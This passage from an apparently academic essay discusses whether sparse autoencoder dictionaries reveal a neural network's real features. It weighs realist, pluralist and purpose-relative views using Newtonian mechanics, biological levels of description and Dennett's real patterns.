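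Paulo and Belrose take the more cautious view that a dictionary is a useful decomposition, not a list of the network's true features. Barez and colleagues also remain agnostic about the mathematical form of features and treat current methods as "operational approximations" shaped by their assumptions. This caution is easy to defend, because one dictionary can lack latents that another contains, and even random networks yield latents with good labels. But if a dictionary helps people predict or control a network, they will want to know why. A realist can say that this success would be a miracle if the dictionary corresponded to nothing in the network.

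Brading accepts only a limited version of this argument. A theory's success supports the claim that it is roughly right about the parts of the world relevant to that success, but not the claim that the world has one correct structure, because different patterns can be robust in different contexts. By this reasoning, a dictionary useful for detecting sentiment may be roughly right about how the network handles sentiment without being right about anything else.

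Brading also uses an analogy from Newton's mechanics to explain why some patterns deserve more belief than others. Someone can take any moving body as the standard of uniform motion and then invent forces to account for how everything else moves. Finding a standard for which simple forces between bodies are enough is still a discovery, because the search could have failed. With enough latents, an SAE can always find some sparse description of a finite sample, so finding one is not much of a discovery. Finding the same directions with new text or a different method is better evidence, because such attempts often fail.

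Williams and colleagues reject the idea of a "One True Decomposition". They point out that feature splitting is a problem only if we assume there is one correct way to divide up a network. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without asking which of these is the real level. The firing of a neuron is a single event at one level and the opening and closing of many ion channels at another. On this view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a particular purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly agree, since they think how precise an explanation should be depends on what people want to do with it.

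This account fits base64 well. Letters and digits are parts of base64 text, and a researcher may have reasons to study either the parts or the whole. The account works less well for differences between seeds. Two SAEs that differ only in seed serve the same purpose, so purpose can't explain why their latents differ. A pair of directions turned by 45 degrees is also at the same level as the original pair. And some dictionaries serve their purpose badly, such as the one whose latent for words starting with S was inactive on "short". Williams and colleagues leave room for such failures, since they want philosophy to help separate real empirical obstacles from artifacts of an explanatory scheme.

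There may also be no sharp line between real features and the rest. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a contribution to a debate about linguistics and language models, applies Dennett's idea of real patterns to neural networks. It expresses more doubt than the philosopher Raphaël Millière does that interpretability will clearly show which algorithms are the real ones. Recurrence between dictionaries also comes in degrees. For example, a direction might return in 60 of 95 runs.

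Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest a position between realism about every latent and realism about none, in which what is stable is sometimes coarser than a single latent. For example, one could be a realist about the plane that contains "blue" and "square" but choose directions within it to suit the task, until experiments on the later layers show that the network uses a particular pair.
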